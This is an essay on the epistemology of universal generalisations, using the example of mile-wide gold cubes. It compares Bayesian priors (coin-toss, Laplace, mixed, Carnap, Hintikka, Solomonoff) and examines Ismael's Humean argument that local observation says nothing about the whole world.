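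Whichever theory is right, a failed search gives knowledge of an absence only if the search would probably have found the thing if it had been there. The speaker's fingers must therefore reach every corner of the pocket, the coins must be large enough to feel, and nobody must drop another coin in while she is counting. Usually these conditions hold, and the speaker knows that she has found every coin. If coins fall through a hole in the pocket into the lining, feeling the pocket is not enough.

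Bertrand Russell also made his census depend on a proper and careful search. He claimed that nobody could support the assumption behind it empirically, but this was too pessimistic. We can test a search method by hiding ten coins in a coat and seeing whether someone who does not know the number finds them all. A good record in such tests is inductive evidence that the method works, though it does not prove that the next search will find everything.

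So a defender can keep premise (2) without giving up knowledge about pockets. No comparable search has been possible for gold cubes, since a mile-wide cube in a distant galaxy would almost certainly make no difference to anything people on Earth have seen. But the speaker knows that the pocket is empty even though the evidence does not entail it. The sceptic therefore cannot reject knowledge of the gold-cube generalisation just because it requires knowing that something is absent. The sceptic needs a further reason why evidence cannot extend beyond the places people have searched.

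### Ramsey's rules for forming expectations

The discussion so far has assumed that an unrestricted generalisation is a claim about all its cases. Ramsey rejects this assumption in *General Propositions and Causality* (1929). He contrasts "Everyone in Cambridge voted" with "All men are mortal". He regards the first, which concerns a limited region, as a conjunction, a set of claims joined by "and". The second looks like an endless conjunction. Ramsey admits that if we ask what would make it true, we cannot help answering that every man would have to be mortal.

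He nevertheless thinks that it is not a conjunction, because nobody could write it out in full and nobody uses it as one. People apply it to particular men, and the only certainty that matters to them is about those cases. He compares an ordinary belief to a map of the neighbourhood. Nobody could steer by a map that went on forever, and a traveller would finish the journey before needing the map's remoter parts.

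Ramsey concludes that an unrestricted generalisation is a rule for judging, of the form "if I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G", rather than a proposition. To believe that all men are mortal is partly to say so and partly to be in the habit of believing, of any man one meets, that he is mortal. His main examples are causal laws, but he says there are other rules of this kind. A person who believes that every gold cube is less than a mile wide would expect that of any gold cube she came across.

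Such a rule is neither true nor false, so knowing it could not mean knowing that it is true of every case. But Ramsey's three conditions for knowledge suggest what it might mean. The rule would not have to be true, but it must not mislead the people who follow it. Ramsey similarly requires undiscovered causal laws to hold only within the range of our possible experience. The agent would then know what to expect of gold cubes if she also had a firm habit of following the rule and had acquired that habit in a reliable way, for example by observing many different gold cubes.

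Premise (2) would not apply to this sort of knowledge, because the rule makes no claim about gold cubes that the agent can never reach. She would still need some reason to expect the cubes she has yet to encounter to be like those she has already encountered. Premise (5) could therefore still pose a problem, though only for cases she might encounter.

The obvious objection is that when people argue about a generalisation, there seems to be a proposition that one side accepts and the other denies. If each side were only describing its own habits, they would disagree no more than one person who says that he went to Grantchester and another who says that he himself did not. Ramsey replies that a rule "cannot be negated but it can be disagreed with". Two people with different rules disagree even if everything that ever happens fits both rules, as long as something could have happened that would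 have fitted only one.

In Ramsey's example, a man refuses a piece of cake because he thinks it would make him ill. Afterwards everyone agrees that he did not eat the cake and was not ill, but his critics still think he was wrong. According to Ramsey, he and his critics disagree because they apply different rules to cakes.

In a more extreme example, the whole human race has always believed that strawberries cause stomach-ache, so nobody has ever eaten one. None of their particular beliefs is false, but they seem to be missing the fact that strawberries would have done them no harm. Ramsey denies that this is a fact. He calls it a consequence of his own rule about strawberries, which he holds because he has eaten them without pain. The people in the example went wrong by not experimenting, and he believes that long enough investigation would lead everyone to the same rules.

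Ramsey also has to explain what it is to deny a generalisation. He says someone who rejects "All men are mortal" may think that a particular man is immortal, or that men of a certain type, if there were any, would be immortal. Others may decline to believe it because nobody has proved it, which is not the same as thinking it false. Similarly, someone might reject the rule about gold cubes because she has found a cube two miles wide, or because she thinks a sufficiently rich civilisation would build one.

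This does not cover a person who thinks that the universe is so big that it must contain a gold cube at least a mile wide. She has no particular cube in mind and no theory about how it got there. Her belief is like the belief that there are people in Timbuktu, but Ramsey can treat that one as an ordinary proposition because Timbuktu is a limited region. He could say that her belief is not a proposition either, but then it is hard to explain why finding such a cube would prove her right. If her belief is a proposition, so is its negation, that no gold cube is at least a mile wide. That is equivalent to the generalisation that every gold cube is less than a mile wide, so the generalisation would be a proposition too.

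## What probability a finite sample can give

If the generalisation about gold cubes is a proposition, an agent can assign it a probability and update it as evidence comes in. This lets us test premise (5), that evidence from the surveyed part does not bear sufficiently on the rest. The result depends heavily on the agent's prior, and three simple priors give very different answers.

As before, a gold cube is small if it is less than a mile wide, and huge otherwise. Let n be the number of gold cubes the agent has examined, all of them small, and let m be the number she has not examined. She wants the probability that the other m are small, given that the first n are. This conditional probability is, by definition, the prior probability that all n + m cubes are small divided by the prior probability that the first n are.

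### Treating each cube as a coin toss

Suppose the agent gives each cube a probability of 1/2 of being small, independently of the others. The prior probability that n particular cubes are all small is then (1/2)ⁿ, and for n + m cubes it is (1/2)ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that m more cubes are all small, given that the n she has examined were. This is (1/2)ᵐ, which does not depend on n.

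Knowing the size of the world does not help much. If the agent knows that there are exactly twenty gold cubes, the probability that all are small starts at 1/2²⁰, a little less than one in a million. After she has seen ten small ones, it is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024. It has risen a thousandfold, but only because she has checked ten of the places where an exception could have been. The probability that the eleventh cube is small is still 1/2, as it would be if the first ten had all been huge. After nineteen small cubes, the probability that all twenty are small is still 1/2.

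This prior gives every possible pattern of small and huge cubes the same probability, so it can look like the fairest one. Rudolf Carnap rejected it in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) because anyone who adopted it would never let past experience influence their expectations. In his example, a hundred things have been observed, and the probability that the next one has some property is 1/2 whether all, fifty or none of the hundred had it. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, points out that this prior never washes out, although Bayesians often reply to worries about priors by saying that enough evidence will wash out the differences.

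The strongest version of premise (5) is true for an agent with the coin-toss prior, because nothing she observes supports any claim about the cubes she has not seen. But her own assumption of independence guarantees this before she looks at any cube.

### Laplace's uniform prior

Pierre-Simon Laplace used a prior that does allow learning. Let θ be the unknown proportion of gold cubes that are small, in a population so large that removing a few cubes makes no difference to θ. The agent treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 alike, so the probability that θ lies in any interval within that range is the interval's length.

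If she knew θ, the probability that n cubes picked at random were all small would be θⁿ. Since she does not know it, she averages over all the possible values:

∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, the prior probability that n + m cubes are all small is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing gives the probability that the next m are small, given that the first n are:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m is 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied it to the sunrise, as Hutter (2007) recounts in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. He believed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the probability that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

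After 1,000 gold cubes, all small, the rule gives a probability of about 0.999 that the next one is small. The probability that the next thousand are all small is about 0.5, and for the next million it is only about 0.001. As the number of further cubes grows without limit, the probability tends to zero, however many small ones have already been observed, because the chance of an exception falls too slowly. That chance is 1/1002 for the next cube, 1/1003 for the one after that if the next is small, and so on, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit.

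The problem remains if the population is finite. If there are N gold cubes in total and the agent has examined n of them, all small, the probability that all N are small is (n + 1)/(N + 1). This is close to 1 only if the agent has examined most of the cubes. Hutter objects that this contradicts scientific practice, since people are confident that all ravens are black although they have observed only a tiny fraction of ravens.

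Weaker claims can become much more probable. After n gold cubes have all been small, the probability that at least 99% of gold cubes are small is 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, which is about 0.99996 when n is 1,000. But in an infinite population, this claim can be true even if infinitely many gold cubes are huge. An agent with Laplace's prior can therefore learn a great deal about the next cube and the proportion of small cubes, but it can't learn that all gold cubes are small.

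### Giving the generalisation its own probability

Under Laplace's prior, the probability that θ is exactly 1 is zero, because a single point has no length. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this the zero prior problem.

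The obvious remedy is to give the generalisation itself some positive probability p, and to spread the remaining 1 − p uniformly over θ as Laplace did. If the generalisation is true, the first n cubes are certain to be small. If it is not, the probability that they are all small is 1/(n + 1), as before. The total probability of the evidence is therefore p + (1 − p)/(n + 1), and the probability of the generalisation given the evidence is

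p / (p + (1 − p)/(n + 1)).

With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.91. In terms of odds, the generalisation starts at 1 to 99, and observing 1,000 small cubes multiplies those odds by n + 1, or 1,001. The new odds are 1,001 to 99, which is a probability of 0.91.

The table compares the three priors after 1,000 small cubes. "Mixed" is the prior with p = 0.01.

| Claim | Coin-toss prior | Laplace's prior | Mixed prior |
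|---|---|---|---|
| The next cube is small | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| The next million are all small | practically 0 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| Infinitely many more are all small | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

Under the mixed prior, the number of unexamined cubes hardly matters. A single huge cube would reduce the probability of the generalisation to zero, and the agent would then reason exactly as Laplace did. But the value of p matters a lot. If p were one in a million, a thousand small cubes would raise the generalisation's probability to only about 0.001, and the agent would need about a million small cubes to reach even odds.

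Hutter gives a general result that explains the difference from Laplace's prior. Suppose every cube the agent ever meets is small, and before meeting each one she writes down her probability that it will be huge. If the generalisation had a prior probability of p, these probabilities add up to at most the natural logarithm of 1/p. For p = 0.01 the limit is about 4.6, however many cubes she meets, whereas under Laplace's prior the sum grows without limit.

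### Carnap's retreat to the next instance

Carnap wanted to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis in purely logical terms. His preferred measure divides the probability equally among the possible numbers of things that have a property, and then equally among the patterns with the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that with four things there are sixteen patterns but only five possible numbers, from none to four. If the things are gold cubes, each either small or huge, the pattern in which all four are small gets a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/16. Each pattern with two small cubes and two huge ones gets only 1/30, so the measure gives uniform worlds a higher probability than mixed ones before any evidence is considered.

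The bias towards uniformity lets the agent learn from experience, but it is not strong enough to support universal laws. When the language has only one basic property, Carnap's measure gives a law the same probability as Laplace's prior, (n + 1)/(N + 1). Carnap found that in richer languages, too, the probability of a law becomes very small as the number of individuals grows, and is zero if there are infinitely many.

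Carnap accepted this result and argued that it does little harm. When an engineer calls the laws she uses to build a bridge very reliable, she is betting only that this bridge, or perhaps every bridge built in the next thousand years, will conform to them. She can be right even if the laws have exceptions elsewhere in space and time. Carnap therefore measured the reliability of a law by the probability that a new instance will conform to it, which can be close to 1 even in an infinite universe. He thought that philosophers had overestimated the role of universal statements in science, since people can go straight from past observations to a prediction about the next case.

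This may be enough for someone who, like Ramsey, thinks of a generalisation as a rule for the cases she will meet. If she has seen 1,000 small gold cubes and will come across ten more in her life, even Laplace's prior gives a probability of about 0.99 that the rule will never mislead her. But Carnap's measure does not show how well the evidence supports the generalisation itself, because it can be high even for a refuted law. If 999 of the first 1,000 gold cubes were small and one was huge, Laplace's rule would still give a probability of about 0.998 that the next one is small.

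### Systems in which laws can gain support

Later logicians showed that the zero result depends on particular assumptions and doesn't follow from probability theory alone. In 1966 Jaakko Hintikka proposed a family of systems that begin with the question of which kinds of thing exist. For example, sorting everything by whether it is a gold cube and whether it is at least a mile wide gives four kinds, one of which is huge gold cubes. A constituent, in Hintikka's terminology, states whether each kind has any members. If at least one kind has members, there are fifteen constituents, and seven of them include no huge gold cubes.

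In the simplest of Hintikka's systems every constituent has the same prior probability, so the generalisation starts with probability 7/15, however many individuals there are. Once the agent has seen members of the other three kinds, only two constituents remain, one with huge gold cubes and one without. As she observes more things without finding a huge gold cube, the probability of the constituent without them approaches 1. Hintikka also introduced a parameter that controls how much evidence this takes, and Carnap's result is the limiting case in which no finite amount is enough.

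Zabell (1996), in *Confirming universal generalizations*, traces the zero result to a postulate of the logician W. E. Johnson. Under this postulate, the probability that the next thing is of a certain kind depends only on how many things the agent has seen and how many of them were of that kind. Zabell shows that a minimal change to the postulate lets generalisations gain support. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, instead adjusts Carnap's method as evidence comes in, so that an endless run of uniform observations has a positive probability.

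Hutter defends a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer could express. It comes from Ray Solomonoff, who combined two old principles: keep every explanation that fits the data, and prefer the simplest. Each hypothesis gets a prior probability of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that specifies it on some fixed universal computer. A hypothesis that needs seven digits gets 1/128, close to the 0.01 in the example above, and one that needs twenty gets about one in a million. Since "all gold cubes are small" has a finite description, its prior probability is positive.

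The length of the shortest program depends on the choice of computer, and no procedure can calculate it in every case. A defender can reply that agents who choose different computers will eventually agree, and that real agents can use approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always lead to agreement.

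### Whether a positive prior is justified

Sometimes an agent's knowledge of the situation justifies a positive prior. In an example from Goodman and Salow's *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), someone takes a coin at random from a bag that she knows contains one fair coin and one double-headed coin. She should start with a probability of 1/2 that the coin is double-headed, and after a hundred heads in a row the odds that it is are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. We have no similar knowledge of how our universe was selected that would justify a positive prior for the hypothesis that it contains no huge gold cubes.

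Karl Popper argued that without such information, the probability of a universal law in an infinite universe must be zero. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he treated the law as an endless conjunction of statements about single cases, each with a probability less than 1. He took these statements to be independent because logic alone does not connect one case to another. If each has probability r, the joint probability of k of them is rᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. Popper concluded that a law's probability cannot be the measure of how well it has stood up to tests.

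Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, challenges two of the argument's three assumptions. Independence is certainly open to challenge. No statement about one cube entails anything about another, but an agent need not therefore treat the first as irrelevant to the second. Independence is a strong assumption, and it is what makes learning impossible under the coin-toss prior. Without it, an endless product of probabilities below 1 need not be zero. Under the mixed prior with p = 1/2, the first cube has a probability of 3/4 of being small. If it is small, the second has a probability of 8/9. If both are small, the third has a probability of 15/16, and so on. The product of all these probabilities is 1/2.

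Popper's zero also commits an agent to a strong belief. If the probability that there are no huge gold cubes is zero, the probability that there is at least one must be 1, so an agent who has never looked at any gold would have to be as confident as possible that a mile-wide cube of it exists somewhere. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton makes a related complaint about probability in general, that an agent cannot express a complete lack of evidence by giving low probabilities to both a claim and its negation. An agent with no evidence may have no good reason to choose p = 0.01, but she has no good reason to choose zero either, and zero is the one of the two that no evidence could correct.

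Popper also held that simpler laws are less probable, because they rule out more. This is right when one hypothesis entails another. "All gold cubes are small" cannot be more probable than "at least 99% of gold cubes are small". But someone who uses simplicity to set priors can compare hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "all gold cubes are small" and "all are small except the 4,017th, the 90,233rd and the 1,000,008th". Neither entails the other, so the simpler one could still be more probable, though showing that it is requires a separate argument.

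The past success of science is not enough to supply this argument. Schurz has developed a method that compares the available ways of making predictions, including induction, and weights their predictions by how well each has done so far. He proves that in the long run this method does at least as well as the best of them. Since inductive methods have predicted better than their rivals, he argues, we are justified in continuing to use them, even for events in the distant future. But he accepts that generalisations claimed to hold for all eternity need further principles. Past success cannot decide between "all gold cubes are small" and "all gold cubes are small until the year 9000", because both have had exactly the same predictive success.

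### Where the sample comes from

The calculations with Laplace's prior and the mixed prior also rely on the assumption that the examined cubes are like a random draw from all gold cubes. More exactly, swapping an examined cube for an unexamined one must make no difference to the agent's probabilities. Carnap thought that inductive logic should treat all individuals alike in this way, and nearly everyone who works on probability makes the same assumption at some point. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not plausible when the agent knows of relevant differences between the individuals. An embedded agent knows of one, since all the cubes she has examined come from her own neighbourhood.

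To see how much this matters, add another hypothesis to the mixed prior: all gold cubes in the agent's neighbourhood are small, but some elsewhere are huge. Let r be its prior probability. Both this hypothesis and the generalisation imply that every cube she examines will be small, so her observations cannot change the ratio between them. The probability of the generalisation becomes

p / (p + r + (1 − p − r)/(n + 1)).

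This probability can never exceed p/(p + r), however large n becomes. If p and r are both 0.01, then 1,000 small cubes raise the probability of the generalisation to about 0.48 instead of 0.91, and no number of local cubes could raise it above 0.5. Hutter's limit on the agent's expected error still holds, but only for the cubes she meets.

Simplicity may help by making r much smaller than p. If the program for the local hypothesis needs ten extra binary digits to specify where the neighbourhood ends and what happens beyond it, that hypothesis has 1/1024 of the generalisation's prior probability. But there are many local hypotheses, with different boundaries and exceptions, and their probabilities add up. The number of extra digits also depends on the choice of computer, since on a machine with the boundary built in, the local hypothesis could have the shorter program.

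Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a generalisation while a great many are sometimes not. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also discusses this question. The formulas above cannot answer it, because they contain only the number of instances. Norton gives the example of Marie Curie, who had prepared only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride when she reported that its crystals have the same form as those of barium chloride. Other scientists accepted this as true of all radium chloride. Her samples also all weighed less than half a gram, but it would have been absurd to conclude that every sample of radium chloride does.

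According to Norton, no general rule separates the good inference from the bad one. Curie's inference was good because mineralogists had established over the previous century that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. No similar fact connects being radium chloride with weighing less than half a gram. Her samples were light because she had to extract them from tons of ore. The gold cubes people have examined may likewise be small because nobody here has had enough gold to make a big one, which should worry anyone who hopes to learn about all gold cubes by counting small ones.

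A more varied sample is better evidence than a larger one of the same sort. Carnap imagines three physicists who each heat a hundred pieces of metal to test whether all metals expand when heated. One uses only iron, the second uses iron and copper, and the third uses six metals. All three get the same number of positive results, but the third has the best evidence. Similarly, a thousand gold cubes from many countries and centuries are better evidence than a thousand from one mint. The varied sample rules out that the cubes are small only because of how one mint works, but it can't rule out a cause common to the whole planet, since all the cubes come from there.

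On Norton's view, an inference from nearby cubes to distant ones is good if a background fact covers both, whether or not the agent knows that fact. To check, she needs evidence that the fact holds in places she has not observed. If Ismael's argument is sound, she could never find such evidence in an unbounded Humean mosaic.

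## Ismael's argument that a part of the world says nothing about the whole

An agent who has seen only nearby gold cubes needs some reason to think that distant ones are similar. In *Humean Disillusion*, Ismael argues that observation can never supply such a reason if the world is as Humeans describe it. Her argument is about laws and chances, not gold cubes, so it needs adapting before it can support premise (5), that evidence from the surveyed part of the world does not bear sufficiently on the rest.

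### Laws and chances as summaries

On David Lewis's best-system account, the laws of nature belong to the best summary of the Humean mosaic, the world's whole distribution of unconnected local facts.

The candidates for the best summary are deductive systems, each made up of some true axioms and everything that follows from them. A system with one trivial axiom would be simple but uninformative, while a list of every event would be informative but far too long. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity with strength, meaning how much information it gives. *Humean Supervenience in the Light of Contemporary Science* (2009) quotes Lewis's definition of a law as a regularity that is a theorem of this system. Lewis also had to restrict the vocabulary because, as Loew, Jaag and Hicks explain in *Humeanism and the pragmatic turn*, someone could otherwise invent a predicate F that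 applies to things only in worlds where a certain long and complicated system is true. "Everything is F" would then give all the information in that system in a single short axiom.

Chances are the probabilities that the same best system assigns to events. Suppose the mosaic contains a million tosses of a coin, about half of them heads, in no particular order. A list of the results would have a million entries, whereas "each toss has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads" is short and still useful. Lewis therefore adds a third standard, fit. A system fits better the more probable it makes the actual course of events.

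Ismael retells a story of David Albert's that explains the appeal of this view. You ask God to describe the world, and God begins to list every event. You say you are pressed for time and ask for something short that will help you get around, so God gives you the laws and chances. But a real agent has to work out the summary herself from the small part of the mosaic she has seen.

### Futures that undermine the chances

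Lewis thought that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing it can guide belief. He expressed this role in the Principal Principle:

cr(A | chₜ(A) = x and E) = x.

Here cr is a rational agent's credence (degree of belief), chₜ(A) is the chance of A at time t, and E is any other information she has, provided it is admissible. If she knows that the chance of heads is 1/2, her credence in heads should be 1/2, unless she has inadmissible information, such as a crystal ball might give her about how the coin will land.

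The Principal Principle causes trouble for the best-system account. Imagine a world that contains nothing but a hundred coin tosses. Fifty have taken place, with 25 heads, and the chance of heads is 1/2. The chance that the other fifty all land heads is then 1/2⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion, and under the principle an agent who knows the chances should have exactly that much credence in it. But if it happened, 75 of the hundred tosses would be heads, and the best summary would no longer give every toss a chance of 1/2. So given that the chance is 1/2, this future is impossible, and her credence in it should be zero. Lewis called such futures "undermining futures".

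Following a suggestion by Ned Hall and Michael Thau, Lewis decided that admissibility comes in degrees. Knowing the chances does give an agent some information about the future, but in a long history it reveals so little about any single toss that she can ignore the problem. Ismael had her own solution, which was to take account of the agent's ignorance. Nobody knows for certain which theory of chance is correct, so an agent should average over all the theories that are compatible with history so far:

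cr(A) = Σᵢ cr(Tᵢ) × chᵢ(A).

Each Tᵢ is a theory of chance, and chᵢ(A) is the chance it gives A. An agent who averages in this way never commits to one theory, so she never has to rule out a future that the theory itself allows.

Ismael once saw this as a point in favour of Humeanism. But the average is useful only if the weights, cr(Tᵢ), respond to evidence. An agent who has seen a thousand tosses, nine hundred of them heads, should give more weight to theories on which heads is likely. Ismael came to think that a Humean cannot explain why the agent should do this.

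### Three premises and an array of integers

The argument has three premises:

- Free recombination: any assignment of physical quantities to points of space and time is a possible mosaic.
- Dependence on the whole: a criterion applied to the entire mosaic determines the laws and chances.
- Indefinite extendibility: the mosaic does not have to be any particular size, and any finite history could continue further.

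If the world is indefinitely extendible, nothing about its history so far requires it to end, though it might still be finite and end tomorrow. Ismael thinks Humeans have to accept indefinite extendibility, because a limit on the size of the mosaic would mean that some events ruled out others, which is the kind of necessary connection they deny. She adds that current physics also allows the world to continue.

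For any finite patch of the mosaic and any theory of chance, free recombination and extendibility imply that some possible mosaic contains that patch but has an overall pattern that supports the theory. For example, a thousand tosses with half heads could be followed by a million with nine-tenths heads, and then by a still longer run of tails. However well a theory fits the patch, its fit with the rest of the mosaic can outweigh this.

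Ismael also makes the argument by sorting all the possible mosaics into classes, according to the theory of chance that each mosaic supports. An observation rules out some mosaics in every class but never a whole class, and she says that it does not change the classes' relative sizes on any natural way of counting. She concludes that no observation gives any information about the chances.

Ismael illustrates this with a patch of a two-dimensional array of positive and negative integers. You are told the patch belongs to an array of indefinite extent and asked what all the numbers add up to, or how probable it is that the total is 667. The numbers you can see do not help, because the hidden ones could cancel them or add any amount to them. Uncovering one more number does not help either. Ismael says that a Humean agent who tries to learn the chances is in exactly this position.

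The comparison makes learning look slightly harder than it is, because one very large number can change a sum completely, whereas one toss hardly changes a proportion in a long series. This does not matter much, since enough further tosses can change the proportion too. More importantly, Ismael later specifies that each integer is independent of the others. If this means only that any integer could appear beside any other, it is the same as free recombination. But if it means that seeing some integers should not change anyone's credences about the rest, it is an assumption about probability that none of her three premises states.

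### What changes for "every F is G"

A single huge gold cube permanently refutes the generalisation that all gold cubes are small, because it rules out every mosaic in which that is true. But a surprising run of tosses could always be a small part of a long history in which the original theory of the chances was right.

On the best-system account, too, a single exception shows that a regularity is not a law, because every theorem of the best system must be true. Ismael's claim that observation has no bearing on what the best system contains is therefore too strong for exceptionless laws, even if it is right about chances.

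A generalisation that could have failed a test also gains something by passing it. Let G be the generalisation that all gold cubes are small, and let E be the observation that a certain region contains no huge ones. G entails E, so the probability of G and E together is just the probability of G, and

P(G | E) = P(G) / P(E).

This is greater than P(G) as long as G had some probability to begin with and E was not already certain. This holds however big the world is and whether or not its regions resemble each other.

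But, as with the coin-toss prior, this gain may arise only because fewer places remain where G could fail. In that case, the probability that the unexamined cubes are small stays the same.

A defender of premise (5) can therefore accept that observation eliminates universal hypotheses, because the premise concerns H, the claim that no unexamined gold cube is huge, and elimination does not by itself support H. Ismael's argument would have to show that an agent in a Humean world has no reason to let the cubes she has examined affect her credence in H.

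### The size of the world and the choice of prior

Ismael thinks extendibility is essential. In a finite world of known size, she says, every observation fills in one tile of the mosaic and leaves fewer possibilities for the whole, so an agent gets closer to knowing the chances whatever its priors.

This is true, but it would be little help to an embedded agent. If she knows that the world contains exactly a trillion gold cubes but can examine only a thousand, her observations leave open what nearly all the others are like. To learn about the rest, she must be able to draw conclusions about them from the cubes she has examined, and knowing the total does not allow her to do that.

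The priors from the previous section show that the choice of prior matters far more than the size of the world. Suppose an agent has examined 1,000 gold cubes, all small. If she knows that there are only 1,000 more, the probability that these are all small is practically zero on the coin-toss prior and about 0.96 on the mixed prior, which gave the generalisation an initial probability of 0.01. If there are infinitely many more, the probabilities are zero and 0.91.

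All of Ismael's premises can be true of an agent with the mixed prior. She can accept that any pattern of small and huge cubes is possible, that the truth of the generalisation depends on every cube, and that there is no limit to how many cubes there might be, and still learn from her sample. So the premises do not entail that observation is uninformative. They are about what is possible, and the conclusion also requires an assumption about how an agent should distribute her credence over the possibilities.

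The argument about classes needs this assumption too. When the classes contain infinitely many mosaics, crossing some out does not by itself determine whether their relative sizes have changed. That depends on the measure chosen, which for an agent updating her credences is her prior. If the measure treats every part of the mosaic as independent, an observation in one place does not change the probabilities elsewhere. Under the measure that corresponds to the mixed prior, each observation of a small cube makes the class of mosaics without huge cubes larger relative to the class with them.

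### Albert and Loewer's reply

Barry Loewer and David Albert replied that everyone has the problem of induction, and that the remedy is a prior favouring mosaics whose large parts resemble the whole. Ismael reports that they also think their opponents have the problem twice. A Humean only has to infer the whole mosaic from a part of it, because the mosaic determines the laws. An anti-Humean, who thinks the laws are something more than everything that happens, must make that inference and then infer the laws from the mosaic.

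Ismael agrees that an agent could adopt such priors, but she thinks that a Humean is not entitled to them. She compares adopting them to choosing priors that link the colour of her socks to the colour of the Queen's underwear. Looking at her socks would then change her credences about the underwear, but she would not be learning anything about it. Humeans say that any future can follow any past, and then recommend ignoring all but a tiny fraction of those futures. They avoid outright contradiction only because they keep a small credence in the rest. She argues that the choice of which futures to favour is also arbitrary, since one could as easily favour mosaics that form a giant American flag. Such a mosaic would have a short description, but its early parts would be a poor guide to the rest.

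To show how much the priors ignore, Ismael considers all the strings of 20,000 integers and says that in the overwhelming majority, the beginning does not reflect the whole. Whether this is true depends on what one compares. In more than 99% of strings of 20,000 heads and tails, the proportion of heads in the first half is within one percentage point of the proportion in the whole string, because nearly all of these strings are evenly mixed throughout. But nearly all the strings that begin with 10,000 heads have about 5,000 heads in the second half, and so about 75% heads overall. What people have observed of the universe is highly ordered, like the run of heads, so Ismael's point holds for an agent in our situation who counts every string equally. It also holds for strings of a fixed and known length, which is another sign that extendibility does not cause the problem.

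But a Humean may not have to count every string equally. Drawing a ball from an urn does not affect the colours of the other balls, and any mixture of colours may be possible. Someone who does not know the mixture can still learn about it from a sample. Her credences about the draws are connected because each draw is evidence about the mixture. Ismael could answer that people trust such samples because they know something about how urns get filled. If a separate coin toss had decided the colour of each ball, the balls already drawn would be no evidence about the others.

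The disagreement is therefore about whether an unconnected mosaic is like a collection of coin tosses. Humeans deny that it is. Lazarovici (2020) reports in *Typicality as a Way of Reasoning in Physics and Metaphysics* that they consider the mosaic contingent but not the product of a random process. Nothing produced it, so no process has chances that would make independence the correct prior. This seems right, and it means that free recombination alone gives an agent no reason to treat observed and unobserved gold cubes as independent. But it also gives her no reason to expect them to be alike. The Humean reply therefore weakens Ismael's charge of near-contradiction more than her charge of arbitrariness.

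She also weakens her own charge of arbitrariness. When she recommends priors of her own, she says that "priors are priors" and that no rational constraint favours one set over another. If so, the priors Albert and Loewer recommend are as permissible as any others. Her remaining complaint is that these priors fit badly with a metaphysics on which nothing makes one part of the world resemble another.

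### Published replies

Albert and Loewer's reply comes from a conversation, but the volume that contains Ismael's chapter also includes two chapters that defend Humeanism against arguments of this kind. According to Loew and colleagues, Loewer rejects free recombination in his own chapter. On his "package deal" account, the same procedure selects the best system and the world's basic properties together. Since no set of properties is given in advance, we have no reason to accept that every combination of them is possible. Loew and colleagues observe that some properties may then turn out to have necessary connections with others, which brings the view close to the one it opposes. An agent also can't use the account to work out which combinations are impossible, so she still has to infer what happens elsewhere from her own small region.

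The other defence, by Wolfgang Schwarz, argues that learning is a problem for the anti-Humeans. Observation and experiment show what happens, but not what must happen or what would have happened in other circumstances. If the laws are something over and above events, many different arrangements of laws could underlie the same observations, and an anti-Humean has to explain how anyone could tell them apart. *Chen on our access to the physical laws* defends this Humean advantage against the reply that anti-Humeans can explain access to the laws just as well. The objection is serious for theories of laws, but it matters less for gold cubes, because "every gold cube is less than a mile wide" is about what happens, and both sides need to reason from observed cubes to unobserved ones.

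Gallow (2022) argues in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances* that even priors also cause trouble for anti-Humeans, who cannot both give every possibility equal credence and let the chances guide their credences as they should. If so, the fact that Humeans must abandon even priors is a weaker objection to Humeanism than Ismael suggests.

### Typical worlds without laws

Lazarovici tries to show that Humeans have a problem whichever prior they prefer. He uses typicality instead of probability. A feature is typical of a set if nearly all its members have it, as nearly all real numbers are irrational. He argues that every reasonable way of measuring the set will give the same result about which features are typical.

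In Ismael's simplest model, a world is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and every sequence is possible. A law is a finite computer program that generates the whole sequence. For example, the world 010101… has a law, because a one-line program can print "01" forever. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all the programs can be put in a numbered list, but there are uncountably many sequences, too many to list this way. Since each program generates at most one sequence, almost all sequences have no law.

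To get closer to physics, Lazarovici fixes everything that happens in one part of the mosaic, such as all of history until now. A deterministic law that fits these facts allows only one continuation. The possible laws can again be listed, but there are too many possible continuations to list, so almost all continuations break every law. If a deterministic law has described the world perfectly until today, it will typically fail tomorrow. Ismael cites this work and claims that the same reasoning applies even among mosaics that have a good summary, so that in most of them the summary of an early part would be a bad guide to the whole.

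Lazarovici discusses the theorem's limits. If the world contains only finitely many facts, the theorem shows only that most worlds have no summary much shorter than a full list. For laws that involve chance, his argument is less rigorous and relies on treating different parts of the mosaic as independent. He also assumes that a reasonable measure gives no weight to any single world, which excludes a prior on which the sequence 000… has a probability of 0.01. He regards such measures as clearly biased, but a defender of simplicity would call the bias justified.

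The theorem has little force against the gold-cube generalisation, because that generalisation leaves nearly everything about the world open. Suppose that worlds are sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, and that a 2 represents a huge gold cube. There are uncountably many sequences without a 2, as many as there are with one, so counting does not show that worlds without huge gold cubes are rare. An agent could give those worlds a total probability of 0.01 while giving each single world probability zero. She would satisfy Lazarovici's condition on measures, and evidence could still support the generalisation. Lazarovici could object that this prior makes her credences about distant parts of the mosaic depend on each other, but that objection would again rest on independence and not on his theorem.

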